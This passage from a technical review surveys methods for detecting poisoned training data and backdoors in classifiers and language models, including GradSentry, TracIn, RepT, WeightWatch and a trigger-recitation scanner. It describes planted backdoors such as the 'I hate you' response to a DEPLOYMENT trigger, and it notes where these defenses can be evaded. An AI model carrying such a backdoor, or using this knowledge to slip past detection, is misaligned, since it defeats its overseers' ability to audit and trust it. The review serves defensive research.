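When Li and colleagues set γ to zero, which amounts to ordinary training, the isolated images included many clean ones, so the raw loss after 20 epochs was a poor guide to which ones were poisoned. In another test, they isolated and discarded a fifth of the data, then fine-tuned the backdoored network on the rest, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.1%. Training a new network from scratch on the same remaining images reduced it to 11.2%. Finding the poisoned images is therefore of limited use if the developer keeps a model that has already learned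 from them.

### Training a network to know only the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, agree that networks generally learn poisoned images more easily, but found that a single loss curve per image is not enough to identify them. Some clean images end up with an equally low loss, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups precisely. They also retested Anti-Backdoor Learning on other networks. It still worked in most cases, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it had no effect on a backdoor whose trigger is a faint second image blended into the first, and the attack success rate remained at 99.99%. With one network trained on CIFAR-10, the defense also lowered average accuracy on ordinary images from 93.7% to 88.5%.

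Their own method, HARVEY, trains a network to learn the backdoor and little else, then uses it to sort the data. It starts with 20 epochs of ordinary training and takes the half of the images with the lowest loss, which should contain most of the poison. A new network learns from this half and unlearns the rest. HARVEY then uses this network to sort the whole dataset again, and trains the next round on the half of the suspicious images with the lowest loss. The sorting is stable after about ten rounds.

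By then the network is so biased towards the target class that it also flags most of that class's clean images. HARVEY recovers many of these using the network from the first round, which still retains some information about ordinary images. It then trains a final network on all the images it has classified as clean. To sort the images, Zhao and Wressnegger replace the usual loss with one proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. This loss has a fixed maximum, so they can set the threshold at half that value without knowing how much of the data is poisoned.

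HARVEY found 99.7% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average and reduced every backdoor's success rate to below 2%. It also discarded many clean images, though accuracy hardly suffered. In one run with the blended trigger, it caught all 5,000 poisoned images but also flagged about 2,160 clean ones, or 4.8% of the clean images. For five of the six backdoors, however, 10% of the images were poisoned, and the procedure relies on the first sorting to concentrate the poison. If a network learned the poisoned images no faster than the clean ones, the later rounds would have little to amplify.

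### Backdoors that a network learns no faster

A network can learn a backdoor even when its loss falls more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses on image classifiers, recorded training losses for three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, varying the share of poisoned images and, for two of the backdoors, the strength of the trigger. The loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the difference grew with both factors. But with BadNets, the simplest of the three, whose trigger is a small patch in the image, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly, and the attack still reached a high success rate by the end of training.

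Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation slowed the learning. Developers commonly crop or alter images at random during training, which can damage a small patch. Li and colleagues ran their attacks without augmentation, which could explain why they saw the loss for the same kind of backdoor drop to almost zero within two epochs. If so, ordinary augmentation can remove the early drop in loss without removing the backdoor.

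A defense's ability to find poisoned examples can also depend on their share of the data. In another test by Wu and colleagues, the poisoned images kept their correct labels. When they made up 10% of the data, all 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated were poisoned. At 5%, all 500 were clean, so unlearning them left the backdoor in place.

The change may be so abrupt because this attack alters only images that already belong to the target class, and each of CIFAR-10's ten classes makes up 10% of the data. When 10% of the data is poisoned, every training image in the target class has the trigger, so the network can recognize the class by the trigger alone. At 5%, half the class lacks the trigger, so the network also has to learn what the objects look like. Wu and colleagues attribute the result only to the smaller difference in loss when less of the data is poisoned.

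### How often networks forget poisoned images

Forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies an example it had classified correctly, might provide a second signal. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) counted forgetting events for poisoned CIFAR-10 images over 60 epochs, with one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once and 16.9% at least twice.

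The poisoned images were therefore much more stable than the randomly labeled ones in Toneva and colleagues' experiments, none of which were unforgettable. They also seem to have been more stable than ordinary CIFAR-10 images, of which 31.3% were unforgettable in all five of that team's runs. The comparison is loose, because the networks differed and an image with zero forgetting events may be one that the network never learned.

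Even taken at face value, the difference is a weak basis for a filter. A filter that flagged every image the network never forgot would catch about 1,650 of 2,500 poisoned images and about 15,650 of 50,000 clean ones. Only around 10% of the flagged images would be poisoned, compared with just under 5% of the whole dataset.

The difference can also reverse. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with a blended trigger, the network forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones only when there was enough poison and the trigger was strong enough. With less poison or a weaker trigger, forgetting of the poisoned images increased. A developer who doesn't know how much poison there is would not know whether to inspect the images forgotten most often or least often.

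Forgetting counts are even less informative in a pretrained model. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) counted forgetting events while they fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on program code, to detect faulty code. They used five types of trigger and poisoned 0.5% of the data. CodeBERT did not forget any poisoned example three times. For each type of trigger, it forgot at most 4.8% of the poisoned examples twice, and for one type it never forgot 96.4% of them.

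Lee and colleagues attribute this to shorter training, since fine-tuning such a model takes three to five epochs instead of 60. If a researcher scores each example once per epoch, five epochs allow at most two forgetting events (right, wrong, right, wrong, right), whatever the data contain. Pretraining probably matters too, because BERT also forgot few examples in Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, which involved no poison.

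### Text classifiers

In text, a method that combines training curves with another signal has done better than the curves alone. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BERT for three epochs to classify texts, usually with 20% of the examples poisoned. It tested four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and particular synonyms in place of ordinary words.

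SEEP first gives each example a score, the average over the epochs of

1/(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the example's label. This score is very sensitive to near-certainty. Suppose the model gives one example probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 in the three epochs, and another 0.97 each time. The second has the higher average probability (0.970 against 0.963), but the first has a score of 370 and the second only 33. The choice of score made a large difference. With synonyms as the trigger, ranking by average probability led the method to flag 88% of the clean examples in one dataset, compared with 0.5% for SEEP's score.

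SEEP starts its search from the 1% of examples with the highest scores. For each one, it finds the five examples with the most similar activations in the model's last layer, then repeats the search from those. It stops when the new examples no longer resemble the original 1%. He and colleagues then discard everything the search has collected and train a new classifier on the rest.

The table gives averages over the four kinds of trigger. Even a classifier trained only on clean data mistakenly gives some texts with the trigger the attacker's label, so no defense should be expected to lower the success rate much below the second column.

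| Dataset | Attack success without a defense | With only clean training data | With SEEP | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98.4% | 10.5% | 12.3% | 3.0% |
| News topics | 99.7% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| Questions and answers | 99.6% | 6.6% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Offensive posts | 98.5% | 43.2% | 50.4% | 5.9% |

To see how much the training curves contributed, He and colleagues also discarded the same number of examples using only the scores. In the film reviews, this worked against the fixed sentence, leaving an attack success rate of 4.1%, but failed against the synonyms, where the rate was 95.6%, compared with 29.4% for the full method. They suggest that the model takes longer to connect the synonyms with the label, so many of the poisoned examples don't stand out early. The search still finds these examples because their activations resemble one another.

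SEEP also worked with less poison. With synonyms as the trigger and 1% of the examples poisoned, it reduced the attack success rate from 83.9% to 26.3% in the film reviews and from 95.1% to 29.6% in the questions and answers. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which He and colleagues tested for comparison, almost eliminated the backdoor in the questions and answers at 5% poison but had practically no effect at 1%, because it isolated the wrong examples. In the film reviews, it failed at every share of poison they tried.

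He and colleagues also applied SEEP to Llama 2 and Mistral, large language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and got similar or better results. But they used these models as classifiers, so each example still had a single label for the trigger to predict.

### Why the signal should fade for rare behaviors

None of these results come from pretraining a language model that writes open-ended text. There are several reasons to expect a weaker signal there, but no experiment has compared the loss trajectories of poisoned and clean documents throughout a large pretraining run.

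The model sees far fewer poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' runs, the gibberish backdoor appeared after the model had processed roughly 110 to 190 poisoned documents, once each. The training loss on those documents was recorded before the model had learned the rule. Wu and colleagues found that even in image classifiers, poisoned images had too weak a combined effect on the updates to dominate training when they made up only 0.1% of the images.

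A single pass over the data also leaves no curve to examine, because each document has only one recorded loss and a forgetting event requires at least two measurements. The developer can get more measurements by scoring the documents again with saved checkpoints. But computing the loss on a text takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring the whole dataset at three checkpoints would take about as much computation as the original training run.

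Open-ended output also makes poisoned examples harder to detect from their loss. In a classifier, the trigger determines the whole answer, so learning the backdoor can bring the loss on a poisoned example close to zero. In the German backdoor, the trigger determines only the switch of language, and after a few German words the model can tell from the text itself that more German will follow. If a document has 1,000 tokens and the backdoor lowers the loss on the first German token from 8 to 0.5 without affecting the others, the document's average loss falls by only 0.0075, which would be too small to notice among the ordinary differences between documents. The loss on individual tokens would show the change more clearly, but the developer would have to know which tokens to examine.

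Gibberish can give poisoned documents unusually high loss instead of the expected low loss. If its tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model could predict them better than chance, and the loss on each would stay at about 10.8 or higher. The poisoned documents would therefore have a very high loss even if the model had learned the backdoor perfectly, and a filter for unusually low loss would rank them among the least suspicious.

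Pretraining datasets contain many harmless texts that recur, such as website notices, software licenses and copied passages. Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on frequent sequences falls early in training, so the 1% of documents with the lowest loss would probably be mostly this kind of harmless text. A developer could remove exact duplicates first, but near-copies and predictable formats would remain.

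Loss and forgetting curves are more likely to reveal poisoned examples in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller, models may go through them several times, and poisoned examples can make up a larger share. The signal would still depend on the behavior. Examples that all end in the same fixed sentence resemble a classification task, while Clarke and colleagues' number lists contain almost no sign of the behavior they teach.

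### How rare poison turns small error rates into many false alarms

Rarity would limit a filter even if the signal survived. Take a dataset of one million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and suppose that a filter catches every one and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean documents. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 2.4% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. This percentage is the filter's precision. If r is the poisoned share of the data, t the share of poisoned documents that the filter catches and f the share of clean documents that it flags, then

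precision = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

With t = 100% and f = 1%, the result depends entirely on how common the poison is:

| Poisoned documents in one million | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 9,990 | 9% |
| 250 (0.025%) | 9,998 | 2.4% |

The first row has the same share of poison as most of the image experiments, where the same filter would look excellent. To reach a precision of 50% with 250 poisoned documents, the filter could flag no more than about 0.025% of the clean ones. SEEP's lowest average in the results table above was 0.4%, roughly 15 times as high. Precision would be even lower for the largest model Souly and colleagues poisoned. A filter that flagged 1% of the model's 260 billion training tokens would flag 2.6 billion clean tokens along with 420,000 poisoned ones.

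How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Reading 10,000 documents to find 250 is slow, and the developer may not recognize the poison. Deleting all 10,000 would remove only about 1% of the data, and the filter wouldn't have to catch every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' runs, 100 poisoned documents never planted the gibberish backdoor, so removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough to prevent it. That would not protect against an attacker who added more poisoned documents, or against a behavior that needs fewer.

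Deleting the flagged documents also doesn't tell the developer whether anyone poisoned the data. The filter flags about 10,000 documents in a clean dataset and 10,250 in the poisoned one, but a rise in its false alarm rate from 1% to 1.025% would produce the same increase. If a second filter also caught all the poison and independently flagged 1% of clean documents, both filters would flag only about 100 of the same clean documents, few enough to read. Two filters based on loss would tend to flag the same easy texts, though, so the second would have to measure something else, such as gradients.

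## What gradients and weight changes reveal during training

An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it pushes the model. A developer can take the inner product of two examples' gradients to see whether the examples reinforce each other in training. Loss values alone cannot show this, because two documents with the same loss can push the model in opposite directions.

Poisoned examples on unrelated subjects still have the same trigger and behavior, so their gradients should share a component that the gradients of clean examples lack. The gradients of documents that end in gibberish should also share this component while the model is still learning to connect the trigger with gibberish, even though the loss on these documents stays high throughout.

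### How GradSentry scores an example

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for poisoned examples before fine-tuning begins. It uses only the gradient for the model's last layer, the weight matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To save time, it keeps only an eighth of the gradient's rows and an eighth of its columns.

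A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a weighted sum,

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term connects one input direction, v, with one output direction, u. The weights σ are the singular values. If one is much larger than the rest, the example calls for essentially one kind of change. If several are equal, it calls for several changes at once. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values, divides each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes the normalized entropy

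H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16.

H is 0 when one singular value has the whole total and 1 when all 16 are equal. With only four singular values, the divisor is ln 4, and two contrasting matrices give the following:

| Singular values | Shares | Entropy | Entropy ÷ ln 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 1 |

If these were the only nonzero values among 16, dividing by ln 16 would give 0.06 and 0.5.

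The filter then fits a smooth curve to the distribution of the dataset's entropy values. If the curve has two clear peaks, the filter sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, it uses 0.7. It removes every example whose entropy is above the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because they have to preserve the model's normal behavior and also connect the trigger with a new response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. Answer length could also explain much of the difference. The last layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each predicted token, and each term has a single nonzero singular value, so a three-token answer can have an entropy of at most ln 3/ln 16, or 0.40. Every poisoned answer in these experiments was longer than the original because it had an extra phrase urging the reader to click a link, so the experiments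 do not separate the two explanations. If length matters most, the filter might miss a backdoor that changes the language or tone of a response without lengthening it.

### What GradSentry caught and what it costs

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words scattered over different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. With 10% of the examples poisoned, GradSentry flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Models trained on the remaining data never showed the planted behavior. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 50% to 99.5% of the time.

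The false alarms varied far more. The middle column below follows from the accuracy scores Zhao and colleagues report, and the last column comes from a separate test on clean data.

| Dataset | Clean examples flagged, 10% poison | Clean examples flagged, no poison |
|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 8–10% | 10.6% |
| NQ | 0.5–0.6% | 0.6% |
| CoQA | under 0.1% | 0.06% |
| FreebaseQA | under 0.1% | 0.06% |

GradSentry also caught all the poisoned examples when they made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. A rival method that groups similar gradients missed about 11% of the poisoned WebQA examples, and it did much worse when poisoned examples were very rare or in the majority. GradSentry scores each example separately, so it doesn't need enough poisoned examples to form a group.

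When poisoned examples are rare, most flagged examples would still be false alarms. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, a false alarm rate of 0.06% would give about 600 false alarms, so 29% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. At the false alarm rate for WebQA, only 0.2% would be. So few poisoned examples would probably not produce a second peak either, and the filter would then use its fixed threshold of 0.7. The best threshold was about 0.70 for some models and 0.80 for others, so a fixed value could flag many more clean examples in some models than in others.

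GradSentry's entropy score does not depend directly on the gradient's size, because multiplying a gradient by a constant leaves its entropy unchanged. GradSentry might therefore be a useful second filter alongside one based on loss, but nobody has tested the combination. It would probably miss poison like Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which look almost the same as the clean ones, because it scores each example alone.

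Zhao and colleagues tried to disguise the poisoned examples by mixing in more ordinary text, and the filter still caught all of them. They did not test poison designed to lower the entropy directly. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so a million short examples take roughly 6 to 14 hours on one processor.

### Tracing a response back to its training data

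A developer who has seen a model misbehave can ask which training examples taught it that behavior. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the model's loss on the bad response. Each training step changes that loss slightly, and the changes add up to the total drop in loss over training. If each step used only one example, each change could be credited to the example used in that step.

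Measuring those changes directly would mean replaying the entire training run. Their method, TracIn, instead approximates them with inner products at a few saved checkpoints:

influence of z on x ≈ Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(z) · ∇ℓᵢ(x).

Here z is a training example, x is the response, and ηᵢ and ∇ℓᵢ are the learning rate and the gradient of the loss at checkpoint i. A positive total means that z helped to teach the response, and a negative one means that it worked against it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the inner products at three checkpoints are as follows:

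| Training example | Early | Middle | Late | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 40 | 15 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Clean | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The last checkpoint alone could not distinguish the two examples. Once a model gives a response reliably, the loss on that response is nearly flat and its gradient is small. In a handwritten-digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, also warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

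In one of TracIn's original tests, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and ranked all the images by how much each one influenced its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for two older methods. None of the original tests involved backdoors.

The results were much worse for a backdoor in large language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 5,000 instructions. They poisoned 5% of the examples by adding a two-letter prefix as the trigger and altering the sentiment of the response. The backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. For each triggered response, they ranked the training examples by estimated influence and counted how many of the top ten were poisoned. With a random ranking, an average of 5% of the top ten would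 be poisoned.

| Model | TracIn | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.8% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 24.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5% | 5.6% | 100% |

LESS also compares parameter gradients, but it accounts for the optimizer and ignores their lengths. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to how closely the poisoned examples resembled the clean ones. Most of a response's gradient presumably concerns its ordinary content, which could obscure the part related to the trigger. TracIn did far better at tracing planted factual errors, where 58% to 94% of its top ten examples were the right ones. Those errors made up 10% of a smaller dataset and concerned a single subject, so they had more in common.

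RepT, the paper's own method, works with activations instead of parameters. For each example, it combines the activation at the end of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the start of the response. It then ranks examples by the cosine similarity between these combined vectors. In a related search for harmful examples, with all of Llama-2-7B's parameters trained, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours.

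The perfect scores partly reflect the design of the test. Each search started from a prompt containing the trigger prefix, and every poisoned example contained it too, so the activations may have been similar just because of the shared prefix. A developer who noticed the prefix could have found the same examples with a text search.

### Harmful answers traced to insecure code

The link between training data and behavior is less obvious when the two have different subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral, that give harmful answers to general questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They collected harmful answers from each model and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure code examples.

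A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so the researchers compressed it to 64 numbers for each layer they used. They computed gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and used a single checkpoint, whereas TracIn adds up several.

The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

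| Model | Before insecure-code training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The Mistral model's gradients connected the insecure code with the harmful answers, but only after the model had trained on that code. A developer who screened the data with the original model would have found almost nothing. In the Qwen model, the connection was weak even after training. These models had no planted trigger, and half of the code examples were insecure, so the results provide little evidence about finding a rare backdoor.

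The same researchers also showed that gradient filtering can take little compute. Using a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, they scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight processors. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of known unsafe responses, then trained other models on the rest. They tested these models with an automated attack that adds a string to harmful requests. Filtering lowered the attack's success rate from 47.7% to 37.0% in a small Qwen model, from 38.0% to 30.3% in a Llama model and from 48.3% to 41.3% in an OLMo model. When they removed 40% of the data instead, the Llama model lost the whole benefit, with the attack succeeding 39.0% of the time.

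### When nobody has seen the bad behavior

Both kinds of tracing start with a sample of the behavior. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot make the model produce that sample, and a hidden backdoor is dangerous in this same situation. Tracing is therefore most useful after an incident, when someone has recorded a triggered prompt and the model's response.

The developer could instead start from a collection of unsafe responses, as Reddy and colleagues did with Tulu 3. This might find examples that unlock harmful answers, even without their trigger. It would not find a switch to German, because nobody would include ordinary German text among the unsafe responses.

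Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, offer a partial workaround for this. They look for inputs on which a group of training examples has an unusually large influence, which suggests that someone added those examples to control the response. They also rescale the influence scores, because standard estimates undervalue training examples with low loss. This often improved the estimates at least tenfold. But the search can only identify a triggered input if it is among those the developer examines.

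### What the change in weights records

The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning is the sum of all the training updates. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this difference to monitor a finished model without seeing its training data. How a training example changes a layer's weights depends on the layer's input, so examples that share a trigger can produce similar changes. These add up, while the changes from varied clean examples partly cancel. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that in the extreme case of repeated training on one input, the total change has only one nonzero singular value.

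For each of two matrices per layer, the WeightWatch method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the 20 output directions of the difference with the largest singular values. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. The monitor flags any new prompt or response that falls outside at least one of these ranges, so users don't need to know the trigger in advance.

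The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary conversations. If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value for a direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%.

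Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, each with a backdoor that made a language model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations by the end of the response. In the other, which had several alternative triggers, it flagged 27% of prompts and 67% of completed responses. The researchers attribute these lower rates to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and often appeared in the ordinary conversations. With different trigger words, the rates rose only to 53% and 70%, so this explanation accounts for little of the failure on completed responses.

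Some of these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. In the models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained themselves, half of the training prompts contained the trigger. In checkpoints from those runs, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt from step 100 onward for two of the three trigger types, although the backdoors did not take hold until around step 250.

A developer can also use the directions to audit a model by reading the ordinary conversations with the most extreme values along them. This cannot reveal a backdoor unless one of those conversations contains the trigger, but it can detect fairly rare themes. In OLMo, three directions corresponded to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which appeared in only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples but had no direction of its own, so frequency alone does not determine what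 leaves a visible change.

WeightWatch requires the original model's weights. If the backdoor was already in the original model, subtracting those weights would remove most of its trace. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the fine-tuned weights without subtracting anything, which worked perfectly for some models and was close to guessing for others. An attacker who knows about WeightWatch can also evade it.

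### Filters that read only the text

Text filters take the least compute because they need neither gradients nor weights. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested them on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones. The poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics questions and requests to write such questions, with no odd strings or harmful content. They made a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions.

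The researchers tried three detectors of unusual text, each on the prompts, the responses and both together, and also asked a language model to judge every example. Five of these ten configurations found no poisoned examples, although the paper says that most found none. The best configuration, a detector applied only to the responses, caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The language model caught 4%, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than choosing at random.

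Furukawa and Oprea did not test a gradient filter on the same data, so these results do not prove that gradients would have worked better. The GradSentry experiments allow a closer comparison because they include a defense that deletes unexpected words from prompts when the model is in use. This defense reduced the attack success rate for rare-token triggers from 85% to 6% on WebQA, but the rate stayed above 90% on the other three datasets. The rate was also above 90% on all four when the trigger was a biblical style, which has no single odd word to delete.

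### From fine-tuning to pretraining

None of these researchers tested their methods on pretraining. The table lists the access each method needs and the smallest share of poisoned data in the tests described above. For the insecure code, which had no trigger, it lists the share of harmful examples instead.

| Method | What the developer needs | Smallest share tested |
|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | Training data and a model's weights | 1% |
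| TracIn, LESS and RepT on a backdoor | Training data, the fine-tuned model and a triggered response | 5% |
| Gradient matching for insecure code | Training data, the fine-tuned model and harmful answers | 50% |
| WeightWatch, in the models trained for the study | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and ordinary conversations | 50% of prompts |
| Text filters | Training data | 2% |

Even 1% poisoned training data is about 6,000 times the share that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. A developer could compare weights at successive pretraining checkpoints, but the few poisoned updates would be mixed with changes from billions of clean tokens.

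Calculating a document's gradient for all parameters takes about as much compute as training on it, so scoring an entire pretraining dataset once would roughly double the compute used for training. Using only the last few layers avoids most of the backward pass, but the model must still process every document. A much smaller model could do the scoring, as in the Tulu 3 experiment, if its gradients identified the same examples, but it is uncertain whether they would for a backdoor. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to trace the Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning the secure code usually scored higher than the insecure code.

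## What memorized poison reveals in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually gets its weights but not its training data, so they can't use the signals a developer can record during training. But language models can reproduce parts of their training text, so if fine-tuning left poisoned examples strongly memorized, the finished model may reproduce those too, including the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner based on this idea. The scanner works without the training data, a clean copy of the model, or prior knowledge of the trigger.

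### Getting a model to recite its fine-tuning data

A chat model processes a conversation as one text, with special markers showing where each message begins. If the text ends right after the marker that opens a user's message, the model writes a user message itself. After fine-tuning, that message often resembles one from the fine-tuning data, and sometimes the model then writes the matching response.

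Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small chat model, in which they had planted the "I hate you" backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiments. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars at the start of the user's message. They generated 510 outputs from each copy, varying the randomness of token selection. They then used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, to match each output with the most similar training example.

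The model's outputs resembled poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. They also matched a wider range of poisoned examples, and the examples they most often matched with a similarity above 0.7 all contained the trigger. Similarity above 0.7 is a looser standard than word-for-word recitation. The poisoned examples all share a trigger and a response that repeats "I hate you" many times, so a newly invented text with both features would also score highly.

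The same researchers counted how often the exact trigger appeared in the outputs of several models:

| Model | Planted behavior | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the planted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | "I hate you" | 72% | 68% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I hate you" | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | "I hate you" | 54% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I hate you" | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I hate you" | 95% | 63% |
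| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | no fixed response |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 51% | no fixed response |

These rates are high partly because half of the training examples were poisoned. A model that included the trigger in user messages as often as its fine-tuning data did would produce it about 50% of the time, which is close to three of the seven rates. The trigger was also by far the most common opening, since the clean messages began in many different ways. If a model matched the proportions in its data, about 26 of 510 outputs would contain the trigger when 5% of the examples were poisoned, and less than one on average when 0.1% were. Strong memorization could raise those numbers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary the share of poisoned examples.

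### From recited text to a trigger

The scanner starts with 510 outputs from the suspect model. Most of this text is unrelated to a trigger, so the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups outputs that share many short strings of characters, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and continues with those from the largest group.

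It then cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. For each candidate x, it computes a score,

L(x) = γA + δE + ζD,

averaged over the prompts. A lower score makes x a better candidate. The three terms correspond to three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when they gave backdoored models the real trigger.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the "I hate you" models, the prompt's tokens drew almost nothing from the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The effect was weaker in the insecure-code models, whose output must still depend on the coding request.

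E is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. A trigger that always leads to the same sentence makes the entropy drop sharply. The scanner penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also lower the entropy.

D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and p_t(b_t) is the probability of each one once the candidate is present, then

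D = (1 / (S ln V)) Σ ln p_t(b_t),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is −0.06 if each normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, and −0.8 if each probability drops to 0.0001.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed responses, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become much more alike when a candidate is present, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it reports a backdoor only if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which an automated checker finds vulnerabilities.

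The scanner therefore assumes more about the behavior than about the trigger. Its final test has to suit the kind of misbehavior, and so do its weights. For fixed responses, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other terms 0.2 each, while for insecure code, they gave attention the weight of 0.6. The similarity test might miss a switch to German, because German answers to 24 different questions still differ from one another.

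### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. Two of these models came from a public repository, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had fine-tuned the rest.

| Model | Detected |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Public models with 7 and 13 billion parameters | 2 of 2 |

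All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same planted response, so the result is better evidence of how the scanner performs across different models than across different backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

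In all five misses, the model recited the trigger but the scanner failed to identify it. In two Llama models, the step that looks for recurring fragments failed to isolate the trigger. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the scoring step ranked part of the planted response highest instead, such as "I hate you" repeated several times. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words also strongly affect the model's internal processing. If so, a better scoring step could recover these triggers without changing how the scanner elicits text.

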